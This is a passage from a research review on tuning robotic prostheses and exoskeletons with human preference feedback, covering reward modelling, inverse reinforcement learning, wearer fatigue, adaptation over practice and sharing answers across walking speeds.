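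Participants then made 12 comparisons among three curves without knowing which they were walking on: their preferred curve, the normative curve, and an "opposite" curve that deviated from the normative one in the other direction. They chose their preferred curve over the normative one 89% of the time, and over the opposite one almost always. This test is more demanding than comparing against random settings, because the normative curve is the usual goal for a robotic knee.

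All ten participants preferred a different curve from the normative one, and the researchers saw no overall pattern in their choices. But seven of the ten wanted less bend as the leg takes the body's weight, so part of what looks like personal taste may be a shared preference that a better standard curve could satisfy.

Participants were better at judging which curve they liked than at identifying curves. They recognised their preferred curve 74% of the time but the normative curve only 39% of the time, and they mistook the normative curve for its opposite slightly more often than they recognised it. This favours asking wearers which of two settings they prefer rather than how the settings differ.

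Some participants said they had chosen for stability and lack of wobble, and Alili concludes in the 2024 dissertation *Wearable Robotic Solutions for Enhanced Mobility and Balance* that balance is prosthesis users' top priority. For now, this conclusion rests on what participants said, because the measurements do not confirm it. Among the five people with amputations, step symmetry did not clearly differ between the three curves, and neither did the margin of stability, which compares the position and speed of the body's centre of mass with the edge of the leading foot. However, a test with five people and one stability measure could easily miss a real difference, and people may feel a wobble that the measure does not capture.

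### Working out the reward from good walking

A preferred curve sets the target for the knee's motion but doesn't specify which errors matter most. In earlier work, the Huang and Si groups weighted the errors the same way in all four phases of the stride, using weights they had found by trial and error. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A New Robotic Knee Impedance Control Parameter Optimization Method*, argue that using the same weights throughout is biomechanically wrong. When the knee bends to lift the foot clear of the ground, its angle and timing are both critical. Just before the foot lands, the angle matters more than the timing, because the knee has to be straight enough to take the body's weight.

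Their solution is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of good behaviour and works out what reward would make that behaviour the best choice. For each phase, they write the penalty as

*w*₁(Δ*P*)² + *w*₂(Δ*D*)²

where Δ*P* is the error in the peak angle, Δ*D* is the error in the phase's duration, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the unknown weights. The algorithm adds up the squared errors over many strides, counting later ones less, both for the desired walk and for the walk that the current policy produces. It then finds the weights that favour the desired walk by the widest margin, while keeping *w*₁² + *w*₂² no greater than 1.

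In an invented example, the current policy's total exceeds the desired walk's total by 0.2 for angle and by 2 for timing. The margin is widest when *w*₁ is about 0.1 and *w*₂ is about 1, so the new reward weights timing ten times as heavily as angle. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy with this reward, the algorithm compares the resulting walk with the desired one, and the cycle repeats. This is a bilevel optimisation in which the upper level chooses the eight weights and the lower level finds the 12 parameters.

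The 2022 study tested the method only in simulations of walking on level ground and up a ramp. It describes the resulting weights as objective, in contrast to weights set by hand. The calculation is objective, but someone still has to decide what good walking looks like, and in these simulations the target again came from normative knee motion. Unlike a reward model built from comparisons, the method does not use the wearer's stated preferences.

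A later version, tested on people, included the motion of the thigh as well as the knee in the reward. The researchers added the thigh because an above-knee amputation changes how people move the rest of the body, which can lead to hip and lower back pain, according to NC State's *How Modified Robotic Prosthetics Could Help Address Hip, Back Problems for Amputees* (2025). Three people without an amputation and two with one tried it, and the optimisation took no more than 3.5 minutes. Compared with tuning for the knee alone, all five moved the hip through a wider range, and most took longer steps and stood longer on the prosthesis.

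Varun Nalam, who co-led the study, takes such changes as a sign that walking felt more natural. But they are measurements of gait, and a person can take longer steps without finding them more comfortable. It will take much longer to find out whether the method prevents hip or back pain, and the team plans to work with clinicians to study its effects over time.

### Approval by key press

In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained a simulated prosthetic arm using a person's approval as the reward (*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*). A myoelectric prosthesis responds to the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles. The researchers recorded these signals from an able-bodied person who was reaching out, relaxing and pulling the arm back, and the algorithm had to learn to turn them into elbow and wrist movements.

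A trainer watched the simulated arm on a screen, with the target posture drawn over it. Pressing one key gave a reward of 0.5, pressing another gave −0.5, and doing nothing gave zero. The reward from each press faded over the following updates, because the algorithm adjusted itself every five milliseconds, faster than any human can respond.

The algorithm has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and the actor picks the speed of each joint at random from a bell curve. After each movement, the algorithm calculates

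δ = *r* + 0.99*V*(new state) − *V*(old state)

where *V* is the critic's prediction. If δ is positive, the movement turned out better than predicted, and the actor shifts the centre of its bell curve towards the speed it has just tried. As the predictions improve, the bell curve narrows and the arm moves more steadily. After less than ten minutes of the trainer's time, the arm followed the target for most of a test with signals recorded on another day.

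Pilarski and colleagues warn that approval has to be consistent. If the trainer rewards a movement at one moment and punishes it the next, δ stays large, the bell curve widens, and a good controller can get worse. That makes an arm jitter and could make someone wearing a prosthetic leg fall. People do contradict themselves when judging how a leg feels. A reward model tolerates this inconsistency better because it treats answers as noisy and weighs them together before the device changes.

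The trainer in this experiment was also matching a posture shown on the screen, so the result shows that people can teach a known goal through approval alone. It does not show that they could use key presses to find a way of moving they had not already imagined.

### An ankle prosthesis that tuning did not improve

The main evidence against tuning prostheses by human response comes from *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, by Cara Welker and colleagues (2021). Five people with below-knee amputations walked on a prosthetic ankle driven through cables by motors beside the treadmill. The researchers tuned several kinds of controller with CMA-ES, the search method that had cut energy use by 24% on an ankle exoskeleton, and compared each tuned setting with a generic one based on earlier studies.

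| What the search tuned | Parameters | Participant | Energy use compared with the generic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness and work of the heel | 2 | 1 | −3.5% |
| Imitation of muscle and tendon | 3 | 2 | +1.4% |
| Sideways balance torque | 2 | 3 | −1.2% |
| Sideways balance torque | 2 | 4 | +9.1% |
| Ankle torque over time | 5 | 1 | −3.0% |
| Ankle torque over time, peak fixed | 4 | 1 | +5.2% |
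| Ankle torque over time, peak fixed | 4 | 5 | +0.5% |
| The same, with ten minutes per setting | 4 | 2 | +7.2% |

Tuning lowered the participant's energy use in three of the eight tests, never by much more than the measurement error. In six of the eight, the participant used less energy with their own passive prosthesis than with either setting of the motorised one. When peak torque was one of the tuned settings, the search reduced the motor's push almost to nothing, so the ankle worked as a spring.

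The researchers also adjusted the controller in response to comments from two participants as they walked, until the men were happy with it. These settings used more energy than any others the two men tested, 14% and 6% more than the generic setting. This alone doesn't mean the method failed, since neither man was trying to save energy.

Their later remarks are more damaging because they didn't know which setting they were on. One said that the setting he had asked for had "definitely not enough push-off", while the one tuned for energy had a perfect amount. The other found his chosen setting comfortable at first but said that it "didn't feel good later". Judgements made within moments of a change may not hold over a six-minute walk.

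One of these men also completed a search based on preference. He walked on each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the previous one. Each round had 11 exposures to five settings, ordered so that he compared every pair. CMA-ES used scores from these comparisons to choose the next five settings. Afterwards he could switch among three settings in any order, as often as he liked. He ranked the search's starting setting first, the generic setting second and the tuned setting, which he called "too passive", last.

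The tuned ankle was 30% stiffer than his starting setting, about four times the smallest change that people with below-knee amputations can typically feel. The search had therefore produced a noticeably different setting, which he considered worse. But this is one ranking by one person, and a random ranking of three settings would put the tuned one last a third of the time. The search by Taddei and colleagues on a prosthetic knee gave a much better result, though only one of the three people who used its more successful version had an amputation.

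### What may have gone wrong

These failures are consistent with the quick successes with prosthetic knees because the two lines of work define success differently. A tuning policy for a knee succeeds when the knee reaches its target curve, which sensors can confirm after a few strides. The ankle searches had to find settings that saved energy or that the wearer approved of. The Power Knee study did not test for either outcome.

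Welker and colleagues doubt that the controllers were the problem, because they tried several very different kinds, and similar ones had saved energy in earlier studies. They also tested whether two minutes per setting was too short by giving one participant ten minutes, which did not help. But ten minutes is still very little time to learn to walk on a new ankle, and earlier studies in which a motorised ankle saved energy had allowed long practice.

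In the ten-minute test, the energy estimate from the first two minutes typically differed from the later value by 6%, and the two agreed on the best setting in only half of the rounds. If the settings differ by just a few per cent, the search ranks them mostly by noise. The exoskeleton searches used similar two-minute estimates, but the savings available were much larger.

Another possible cause is the missing joint. Someone wearing an ankle exoskeleton feels the torque at their own ankle and can change how they use that joint, whereas someone with a prosthesis has to sense the push through the socket, knee and hip, and has no muscles acting on the ankle. This lack of direct control may be a greater obstacle than the lack of sensation, which is unlikely to be the whole explanation because people with below-knee amputations detect quite small changes in stiffness.

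People with amputations fall more often than other people, and many have discomfort in the socket, so they may also keep to a gait that feels safe, however the ankle is set, rather than one that saves energy. A search that presents one strange setting after another could make them more cautious still. This would explain why energy use barely improved, and it agrees with what Alili's participants said about stability. If so, a search based on preference should do better than one based on energy, and a single trial with one man is too little evidence to reject that. A fair test would give people weeks of practice with the device before asking which setting they prefer, but this was impossible here because cables tied the ankle to the laboratory.

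## What each answer costs, and what fatigue does to it

Longer practice and more questions would both help a search, but they take effort, and the wearer may have little to spare. How many useful answers a wearer can give depends on how much effort each one takes and how quickly the answers get worse.

### What one comparison demands

The most obvious demand on the wearer is movement. In the hip study by Ramella and colleagues, each 45-second comparison covered about 50 metres, and all 12 covered about 600. That is a short distance for healthy adults with an average age of 27.

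Lifting is harder work. Baek and colleagues also tested an elbow exoskeleton on six people, who curled weights of 1 to 5 kilograms. Each exposure required at least one curl, and there were 26 exposures under each of five conditions, so each person did at least 130 curls.

The wearer also has to remember the first setting while judging the second. Ramella and colleagues kept their exposures short partly so that people would not forget the first profile. Comparing each setting with the previous one means less walking, but the wearer's memory of one is always fresher. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list favoring the most recent option among the common biases in human answers in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*.

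If a wearer overrates the newer setting by 0.10 in utility and the noise level σ is 0.20, they will pick it 69% of the time when the two settings are equally good. In the elbow experiment, Baek and colleagues repeated the first setting at the end, so that each setting was the newer of the pair in one comparison and the older in another. A constant bias toward the newer setting then helps and hurts every setting equally.

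Deciding takes attention too, especially when the settings are similar or when one is better in some ways and worse in others.

Finally, bad settings can be uncomfortable, so researchers usually narrow the range they test. Ramella and colleagues kept peak torque between 5 and 8 newton metres so that every profile would be comfortable. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization* (2026), Choe, Chappell and colleagues worked with nine people who had had a stroke, using a device that electrically stimulates the calf muscles to help the foot push off. They first measured the strongest stimulation each person could tolerate at an early and a late timing, then kept all the settings below a line between those two limits. A narrow range reduces discomfort, but the search can't find a good setting outside it.

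### Tired muscles, tired minds and boredom

Muscle fatigue is a loss of the force a muscle can produce. The direct test is to have the person push or pull as hard as possible before and after the task. A less direct measure is the muscle's electrical signal, which shifts towards lower frequencies as the muscle tires.

Baek and colleagues induced fatigue but didn't measure it. Before some conditions, participants did 15 or 30 unassisted curls with the heaviest of their three weights. The researchers call the number of these curls divided by 30 the fatigue dose, and note that it describes the exercise, not how tired participants became. The conditions without extra curls always came first and those with 30 came last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of time.

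Mental fatigue makes it harder to pay attention and weigh options. Researchers can ask people how tired they feel or look for slower and less consistent answers. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, measures workload, or how demanding a task felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Heavy workload causes fatigue, but someone can find a short task very demanding without being tired afterwards.

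Researchers usually measure boredom with a rating. Rest helps tired muscles, but it may not help someone who finds the questions tedious. Both tired and bored people may start satisficing, which means giving a quick, acceptable answer instead of thinking the question through. An extreme form is choosing the same option for every question.

### If tiredness doubled the noise

The simplest way to represent a tired wearer in a reward model is to increase σ. Suppose, for illustration, that tiredness doubles σ from 0.20 to 0.40 in the earlier example with ties, where the utility difference was 0.25 and ε was 0.15. The doubling is an assumption, not a measured effect.

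| Answer | Rested, σ = 0.20 | Tired, σ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Better setting | 69% | 60% |
| No preference | 29% | 24% |
| Worse setting | 2% | 16% |

When the wearer is tired, the share of right answers falls only modestly, but wrong answers become seven times as common. The odds that a setting the wearer names is the better one drop from about 30 to 1 when rested to less than 4 to 1 when tired.

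Even with a model that allows for the extra noise, it takes on average about four of the tired wearer's answers to provide as much evidence about which setting is better as one of the rested wearer's. Asking more questions to compensate could therefore make the problem worse, because the extra questions also tire the wearer.

Ties also become less common in the example, but a wearer who is satisficing might say "no preference" more often to finish the session sooner. If ties become more common while the questions stay equally hard, the wearer may be losing interest, and increasing σ would be the wrong correction. Tiredness can also change which setting the wearer prefers, which no value of σ can represent.

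### Ten people with paralysis and 153 pairs

The number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of settings. *n* settings give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 6 settings give 15 pairs and 18 give 153. The 40 torque profiles on Ramella's list give 780 pairs, which would take almost ten hours to compare at 45 seconds each.

Keshav Shankar, Dan Ding and Wei Gao tested how people cope with such a list in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*. Their participants were ten adults, aged 45 on average, with partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. They averaged 48 out of 91 points on a standard scale of independence in movement and self-care.

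The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot with an arm fetching things in a kitchen. They gave their preferences for its speed, how often it gave notifications and how far it stayed from the user. Each person used three methods, in an order that varied between people:

- In a questionnaire, they chose a level for each behaviour in seven situations. This took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
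- In the pairwise method, they compared two versions of the robot's behaviour at a time. Covering every pair required 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then participants had completed 41 ± 2.
- In the third method, they watched the whole task in stages and commented freely, by speaking or typing. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, and the comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

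At 44 seconds each, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. The researchers set the time limit beforehand, so the figure of 41 comparisons reflects how fast people answered, not when they became too tired to continue.

On the Task Load Index, free comments had a lower workload than pairwise comparisons on all six scales. They were also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, and people felt they had performed better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher than with the questionnaire, which the researchers attribute to one participant who was severely fatigued after coming straight from the pairwise comparisons. Without that person, free comments scored better on these two scales as well. Excluding someone after seeing the results is weak evidence, and the researchers give the scores only in a chart. Still, the case suggests that fatigue from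 one part of a session can distort ratings in the next.

### From a remark to a rule

Free-form comments save effort only if software can turn them into behaviour. Shankar's system does this with large language models. A model goes through the task stage by stage and sorts the person's remarks and background into categories that occupational therapists use, such as muscle weakness, habits and surroundings. From these it derives a default for each behaviour, with exceptions and reasons. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when approaching from the side, because the user said that side approaches felt unsafe.

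The model then turns the defaults and exceptions into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a setting. Since a language model may produce a different result each time, the system runs the whole process ten times. Finally, a second model from another company scores each set of trees for logical structure, and the system keeps the best one. If all ten have structural faults, the system stops and flags them for human review.

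Two experts traced all 42 derived preferences into the trees and found no errors. The second model scored 97% of deliberately damaged trees correctly. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people had said, and most participants were willing to use a robot that followed the rules. However, the participants only reviewed the rules, and Shankar and colleagues did not compare the resulting behaviour with what the questionnaire or the pairs would have produced. The study therefore shows that commenting is easier than judging dozens of pairs, but not that it leads to better settings.

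The comparison also put the pairwise method at a disadvantage, because hardly anyone would tune a device by asking about every pair. If answers are consistent, a knockout tournament finds the favourite among 18 settings in 17 comparisons, since each one eliminates a setting. At the participants' pace, that would have taken about 12 minutes. A reward model may need fewer comparisons, because each answer also gives information about similar settings.

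Shankar and colleagues wanted all the pairs because preferences can be circular, but their example isn't circular. In it, a user prefers fast to slow and silent to talkative but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. The two parameters interact, and a utility for each combination of speed and talkativeness can represent that.

The study's results are a limited guide to worn devices because participants watched videos of a robot. Comparing pairs on an exoskeleton would be more tiring because the wearer has to walk. Commenting would also be harder, since people can easily say that a robot is too fast or too close, but can't always say whether a push comes too early or too late.

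### Do answers get worse during a session?

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects human feedback in reinforcement learning. They cite survey research in which people's answers changed greatly in the later stages. They add that people also gain experience as they go, which could improve later answers.

Some of the best evidence on consistency comes from people judging videos. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can. Even this left some of them bored and mentally exhausted, and one called the task "incredibly tedious". Some also changed their criteria along the way. One participant at first thought the robot must never knock the can over, but cared less about this after seeing that it could pick up a fallen can.

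The researchers then built a labelling system, also called FARPLS, to make the task easier. It marks key moments in the videos, such as collisions, and highlights unusual features. It starts with clearly different pairs so that people can settle on their criteria. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then praises the person for a consistent answer or suggests a break after an inconsistent one.

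Forty-two new participants each judged 115 pairs, ten of which were repeats. Half of the participants used FARPLS, and the other half used a plain screen with two videos.

| | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total time judging | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Boredom, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Mental challenge, out of 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own answers, out of 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |

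The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, while those in mental challenge and confidence were not. People using the plain screen were less consistent but not clearly less confident, so asking wearers how sure they are may be a poor way to check whether their answers are still reliable.

Lyu and colleagues use consistency as a stand-in for attention and fatigue, but people also contradict themselves when two options are almost equally good. FARPLS changed the information, the order and the feedback at once, and its users spent 39% longer on the task, so the gain in consistency may not come from less fatigue. One overall score per person also can't show whether answers worsened over time. Participants got faster as they went on, but this could reflect practice or carelessness.

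Late answers can also get worse because the questions get harder. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people compared each pair of clips of its movement. For comparison, the researchers trained other walkers with error-free answers from a computer that knew the true score.

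The two kinds of answers worked about equally well until the last round. After that round, the walker trained to stand reached 61% of the reference performance with people's answers and 96% with computer answers. The gaps for walking and running were smaller. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggled once the clips all looked close to the target behaviour. An exoskeleton search narrows in the same way, so a wearer who makes more mistakes towards the end is not necessarily tired.

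### Which studies measure fatigue

No published study appears to have directly measured how the reliability of a wearer's answers changes during a session. There are only hints, such as the less stable third run that Taddei and colleagues attributed to possible fatigue. Most studies of worn devices, and Liu and colleagues' survey of exoskeleton assistance, mention fatigue as a reason to keep the search short.

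| Study | What people judged | How fatigue comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | Videos of an assistive robot | Workload measured with ratings |
| Lyu and colleagues | Videos of a robot arm | Measured indirectly through repeated answers, with ratings of boredom and mental challenge |
| Baek and colleagues | Ankle and elbow exoskeletons | Induced in the elbow study by a set number of curls, but not measured |
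| Choe and colleagues | Muscle stimulation after a stroke | Allowed for in the order of settings and in the gait analysis |
| Ramella and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | A reason for asking only 12 questions |
| Liu and colleagues, six hip parameters | Hip exoskeleton | A reason for breaks and a short search |
| Arens and colleagues | Back exosuit | The effort of lifting is a reason for asking few questions |

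Existing data might show whether answers get worse over time. The files that Arens and colleagues published with *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* include results from tests of the smallest change that wearers can feel. Unlike preferences, answers in these tests are right or wrong, and the files record whether each was correct and which block of the experiment it came from. If the blocks are numbered in the order people completed them, anyone could check whether accuracy fell in later blocks for differences of the same size.

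Baek's ankle experiment would also suit such an analysis. It used 101 settings at each speed in an order that did not depend on the answers, so the questions did not get steadily harder, as they do in a search that narrows. Counting the answers that contradicted participants' own ratings, early and late in the session, would give a simple measure of reliability.

### Designing a session around the wearer

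Rest is the simplest remedy for fatigue. Liu and colleagues gave participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and limited each day to less than two hours, so their six runs of about 21 minutes each had to be spread over more than one day. Baek and colleagues gave people at least five minutes of rest between walking speeds, and more if they wanted it. In the elbow study, participants rested until they felt ready.

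A five-minute break takes as long as six or seven of Ramella's comparisons. If tiredness has doubled σ and the break fully restores the wearer, those six or seven tired answers would provide less information than two rested ones, and three comparisons after the break are enough to make up for the lost time. Real breaks will restore people only partly, and a long one makes it harder to remember the last setting. Choe and colleagues avoided the memory problem by starting each bout of walking with the setting that had ended the previous one.

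Shorter exposures also save effort, but an exposure that is too short gives the wearer little to judge. The right length probably varies from setting to setting. Schäfer and colleagues found that people who tuned the hip exoskeleton themselves spent from 2 to 126 seconds on a setting, averaging about 39 steps. Baek's participants could also answer as soon as they had felt enough. This avoids long exposures to obviously bad settings, but it lets a bored wearer rush.

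The order of settings matters because tiredness builds up. If the assistance became stronger throughout a session, growing fatigue could look like a dislike of strong assistance. Choe and colleagues arranged 25 settings in a grid of five strengths and five timings, numbered them and took every ninth one, continuing the count from the start when they reached the end. This order includes each setting once, with no overall trend in strength or timing. Consecutive settings also differ by about two steps on average, so that people can feel the difference.

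Their participants walked in five six-minute bouts at 70% of their comfortable speed, alternating between 30 seconds with stimulation and 30 seconds without. The researchers measured a setting's effect on gait by comparing each stimulated half-minute with the unassisted one just before it, which cancels out much of any slow change due to fatigue or practice. However, participants experienced no setting during half of the walking.

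Allowing "no preference" spares people from struggling to choose between settings that feel the same, and repeating a question can show when answers become unreliable. But ten repeats on a worn device would take seven and a half minutes at Ramella's pace, and would still give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If the true figure is 79%, the estimate would typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Repeats are therefore better for studying fatigue across a group than for deciding when to give one wearer a break. When repeats do show that answers have become noisier, the model can give later answers less weight.

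### Why patients may tire sooner

Most of these protocols were tested on healthy young adults. The five people in Liu's study were 25 on average, and Lyu's video judges were 23. Walking usually takes more energy after a stroke or an amputation, so the same 45-second comparison is more tiring. Fatigue is itself a symptom for some people, including many with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Schäfer and colleagues consider long optimisation procedures impractical, especially for the elderly and people with gait impairments.

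Patients may also give noisier answers from the start if an injury has dulled feeling in the leg or if the device acts through a socket. But they have a stronger reason to answer carefully than a volunteer who will never wear the device again. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which people with a personal interest in a task did better than people working for a reward. Such motivation could offset some of the boredom, but not the muscle fatigue.

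The number of questions should therefore depend on how much the person can tolerate. Suppose someone can walk for 12 minutes in one visit, with rests. If they spend three minutes getting used to the device and three testing the final setting, six are left for the search. That is enough for eight comparisons in separate pairs at Ramella's pace, or 13 if each setting is compared with the one before. If this person's σ is 0.40 instead of 0.20, the 13 answers provide about as much evidence as three or four from the rested wearer in the example.

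## When practice, fatigue and task change what the wearer wants

Those 13 answers are useful only if they all reflect the same preference. A wearer who picks A over B early in a session and B over A later may have misjudged one of the comparisons or come to prefer B. A reward model represents misjudgements with the noise σ and a changed preference with a change in the utilities.

### Why a fixed model confuses the two

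Suppose a wearer compares A with B twenty times over a long session. For the first ten comparisons, A's utility is 0.25 higher than B's. Then the wearer gets used to a stronger push, and for the last ten, B's utility is 0.25 higher than A's. With σ at 0.20 and no ties, the wearer picks A about nine times in the first ten comparisons and about once in the last ten.

If a wearer chooses A ten times and B ten times, a model with fixed utilities gives the two settings equal utility. The order of the answers has no effect, because the model multiplies their probabilities together. If the model also estimates σ, it will attribute similar reversals of preference between other pairs of settings to inconsistency in the wearer's answers.

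Random mistakes cancel out, so the model should keep every answer and collect more. After a real change in preference, it should discard the old answers, because keeping them biases the estimate towards what the wearer used to want. Someone whose ideal peak torque has risen from 10 to 16 newton metres may end up with 13, which is now too weak for them.

Asking the same question twice can separate noisy answers from a change in preference, at least across a group. With the numbers above, people whose preference is stable contradict themselves on 19% of repeated pairs, switching from A to B as often as from B to A. If their preference reverses from A to B before the question is repeated, 80% switch their answer from A to B and 1% switch from B to A.

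Events can also change a preference suddenly. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who slows down to let an aggressive car merge, gets frustrated, and blocks the next car that tries. In a model with a single reward function, the second choice counts as noise. Basu and colleagues model the driver as having several moods, each with its own reward function, and use linked series of questions to learn what triggers a switch. They tested this only in driving simulations. A similar model might suit exoskeleton wearers who come to dislike strong pushes after a badly timed one, but it needs more answers than a model with a single reward function because it has more to learn.

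### Two hours to get used to an ankle exoskeleton

Wearers keep changing with practice for much longer than a typical search lasts. Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, studied 15 people who had never used an assistive device. They walked with a motorised exoskeleton on each ankle on six days, for nearly ten hours in total. On the first day they tried a generic torque profile, the average result of an earlier search with ten people. On each of the other five days they practised for 72 minutes and then completed six-minute tests.

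At first, the generic torque cut energy use by 10% compared with the same exoskeleton at zero torque. After training, the same torque cut it by 31% in the most successful group, and a profile tuned to each person cut it by 39%. Practice therefore accounted for about half of the final benefit and customisation for about a quarter. The split is approximate because the 10% is an average over all 15 people and nobody tried a customised profile before practising.

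To measure how long adaptation took, Poggensee and Collins fitted a curve to energy use with the generic torque:

η = *a* + *a*₀e^(−ω*t*)

Here η is energy use after *t* minutes of assisted walking, *a* is the level at which it settles, *a*₀ is the excess at the start, and ω sets how fast the excess shrinks. People counted as expert once the curve came within 5% of *a*. This took 109 minutes for all participants together, but the time depended on the kind of practice.

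| Practice | Variety of settings | Time until energy use levelled off | Final saving with generic torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic torque only | None | 218 minutes | 28% |
| A search for the lowest energy use, continued from day to day | Large at first, then smaller | 131 minutes | 31% |
| The same search, restarted every day | Large throughout | 81 minutes | 18% |

The people whose search restarted every day levelled off soonest, but at a worse level, and some ended up where they had begun. Poggensee and Collins suggest these people may have settled on one cautious way of walking that worked with every setting. A preference search also presents unfamiliar settings, often for less than a minute each, so it may slow the learning that would make some of them feel good. But some variety seems to help, as long as it narrows over time.

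Participants also changed how they moved their ankles. Although the generic torque stayed the same, the exoskeleton delivered less and less mechanical power to them, and the power took about 175 minutes to level off. *Adaptive Response of Muscle Activity to Exoskeleton Assisted Walking* reports that leg muscle activity also fell in ten people during a one-hour training session. The same controller setting can therefore affect the body differently an hour later.

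### A preference from the first half hour

Many preference searches end within half an hour. If the saving starts at 10% and levels off at 31% after 131 minutes, a curve of the fitted form gives a saving of about 17% at 30 minutes, a third of the total improvement. A wearer's first answers may therefore be honest and consistent but still reflect a beginner's preferences.

Many of Poggensee and Collins's participants disliked the assistance at first but had a higher opinion of it by the end. They initially found the generic torque too strong, then grew comfortable with it. Ingraham's newcomers likewise chose more torque as the experiment went on. However, Poggensee and Collins did not measure preferences, and energy use is a poor guide to them because most people cannot feel moderate savings.

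The timing of assistance may settle sooner than its strength. In the group whose search continued from day to day, the time of peak torque came within 5% of its final value after two rounds, or about 36 minutes, and the rise and fall times took less than one round. Peak torque was still increasing after 20 rounds, when it had reached 0.68 newton metres per kilogram of body weight. The fitted curve would level off at 1.02 after roughly 32 hours. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, that is a rise from 48 to 71 newton metres. This extrapolation is very uncertain. The peak time may also have stopped changing so early because its best values lay close to the edge of the permitted range.

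These results come from a search for settings that lower energy use, so they only suggest that a preferred timing will last longer than a preferred torque. If it does, a wearer could keep the timings from the first session and later adjust only the peak torque, for which a dial works well.

The time course will differ for other people and devices. Poggensee and Collins expect hip exoskeletons and devices worn on one leg to be easier to master, and devices that assist several joints to be harder. Neurological disease often makes it harder to learn movements, so patients may need longer practice or more targeted training than these healthy young adults.

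### Sharing answers between speeds and loads

A change of task can alter preferences within seconds, but it is easier to model than practice because sensors can measure walking speed and an experimenter knows how heavy a weight is. Baek and colleagues add such conditions to the reward model. Their Gaussian process predicts the utility of a setting *x* under a condition *c*, with the kernel

*k* = *k*ₓ(*x*, *x*′) · *k*_c(*c*, *c*′)

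The first factor measures how similar two settings are, and the second how similar two conditions are. Two utilities are strongly correlated only if both factors are high. An answer given at one speed therefore affects predictions for nearby speeds more than for distant ones.

The ankle study covered 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 metres per second. Baek and colleagues rescaled the speeds to run from 0 to 1 and used a length scale of 0.50. For the same setting, this gives a correlation between utilities of 0.61 at neighbouring speeds and 0.14 at the slowest and fastest speeds.

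They compared this model with two simpler ones. Independent learning fits a separate model to each condition. Pooled learning fits one model to all the answers and ignores the conditions, so it recommends the same setting at every speed.

To test whether similar conditions produce similar preferences, the researchers fitted a separate reference map for each person in each condition, using all their answers. In both the ankle and elbow studies, the maps became less alike as the conditions became more different. All six participants in each study showed this trend, though it was nearly flat for one person in the elbow study.

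They then gave each model the answers from only five exposures per condition and measured how well its predicted utilities correlated with the reference maps.

| Model | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared between similar conditions | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Pooled | 0.64 | 0.39 |

To match the shared model, independent learning would have needed about 7.9 exposures per speed for the ankle and 6.0 per condition for the elbow. For the ankle, the shared model therefore needed about 37% fewer exposures, so the wearer would try 15 settings over all three speeds instead of about 24. For the elbow, it needed about 17% fewer, which saves only about five exposures out of 30 over the five conditions.

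The smaller saving for the elbow may be partly because its conditions were far apart. Four conditions paired a light or heavy load with either no curls or 30 tiring curls beforehand, and the fifth used a medium load after 15 curls. With the same length scale, the correlation between the fifth condition and each of the others was 0.37. Conditions that differed only in load, or only in curls, had a correlation of 0.14, so little information could be shared between them in the model.

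The method is most useful when there are few answers. After 20 exposures per speed, its advantage for the ankle had shrunk from 0.076 to 0.015. For the elbow it had become a small disadvantage, but that comparison favours independent learning, because the independent reference map came from 26 exposures, including those 20.

Predicting answers that a model has not seen is a better test, and the shared model beat independent learning on this test throughout, but the gains were small. After five exposures per condition, the shared model gave the elbow wearers' actual answers a typical probability of only 37%, compared with 33% for guessing among three replies. The pooled model did slightly better than the shared model.

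A wearer who has already tuned the device at other speeds gains more. Adding all the answers from the other two speeds to five exposures at the new one raised the correlation for the ankle from about 0.64 to 0.78. Ignoring speed worked almost as well in this case.

### When sharing does harm

If preferences under two conditions have little in common, answers from one make the model worse at predicting preferences under the other, which is called negative transfer. Baek and colleagues studied it in simulation by blending two kinds of preference landscape, one that changed smoothly between conditions and one generated separately for each condition.

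After five exposures per condition, the shared model's estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the true utilities when the landscapes were entirely smooth, compared with 0.44 for independent learning. The shared model did worse than independent learning when the landscapes were entirely unrelated, by an average of 0.12 over searches of 5 to 50 exposures. It was still worse when the smooth part made up a quarter of the blend.

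At an even blend, sharing did not change the map's accuracy but slightly improved the recommended settings. This can happen because a search can recommend a good setting without an accurate map of the bad ones. The shared model also beat the pooled model at every blend, so keeping track of the condition helped even where sharing made the results worse.

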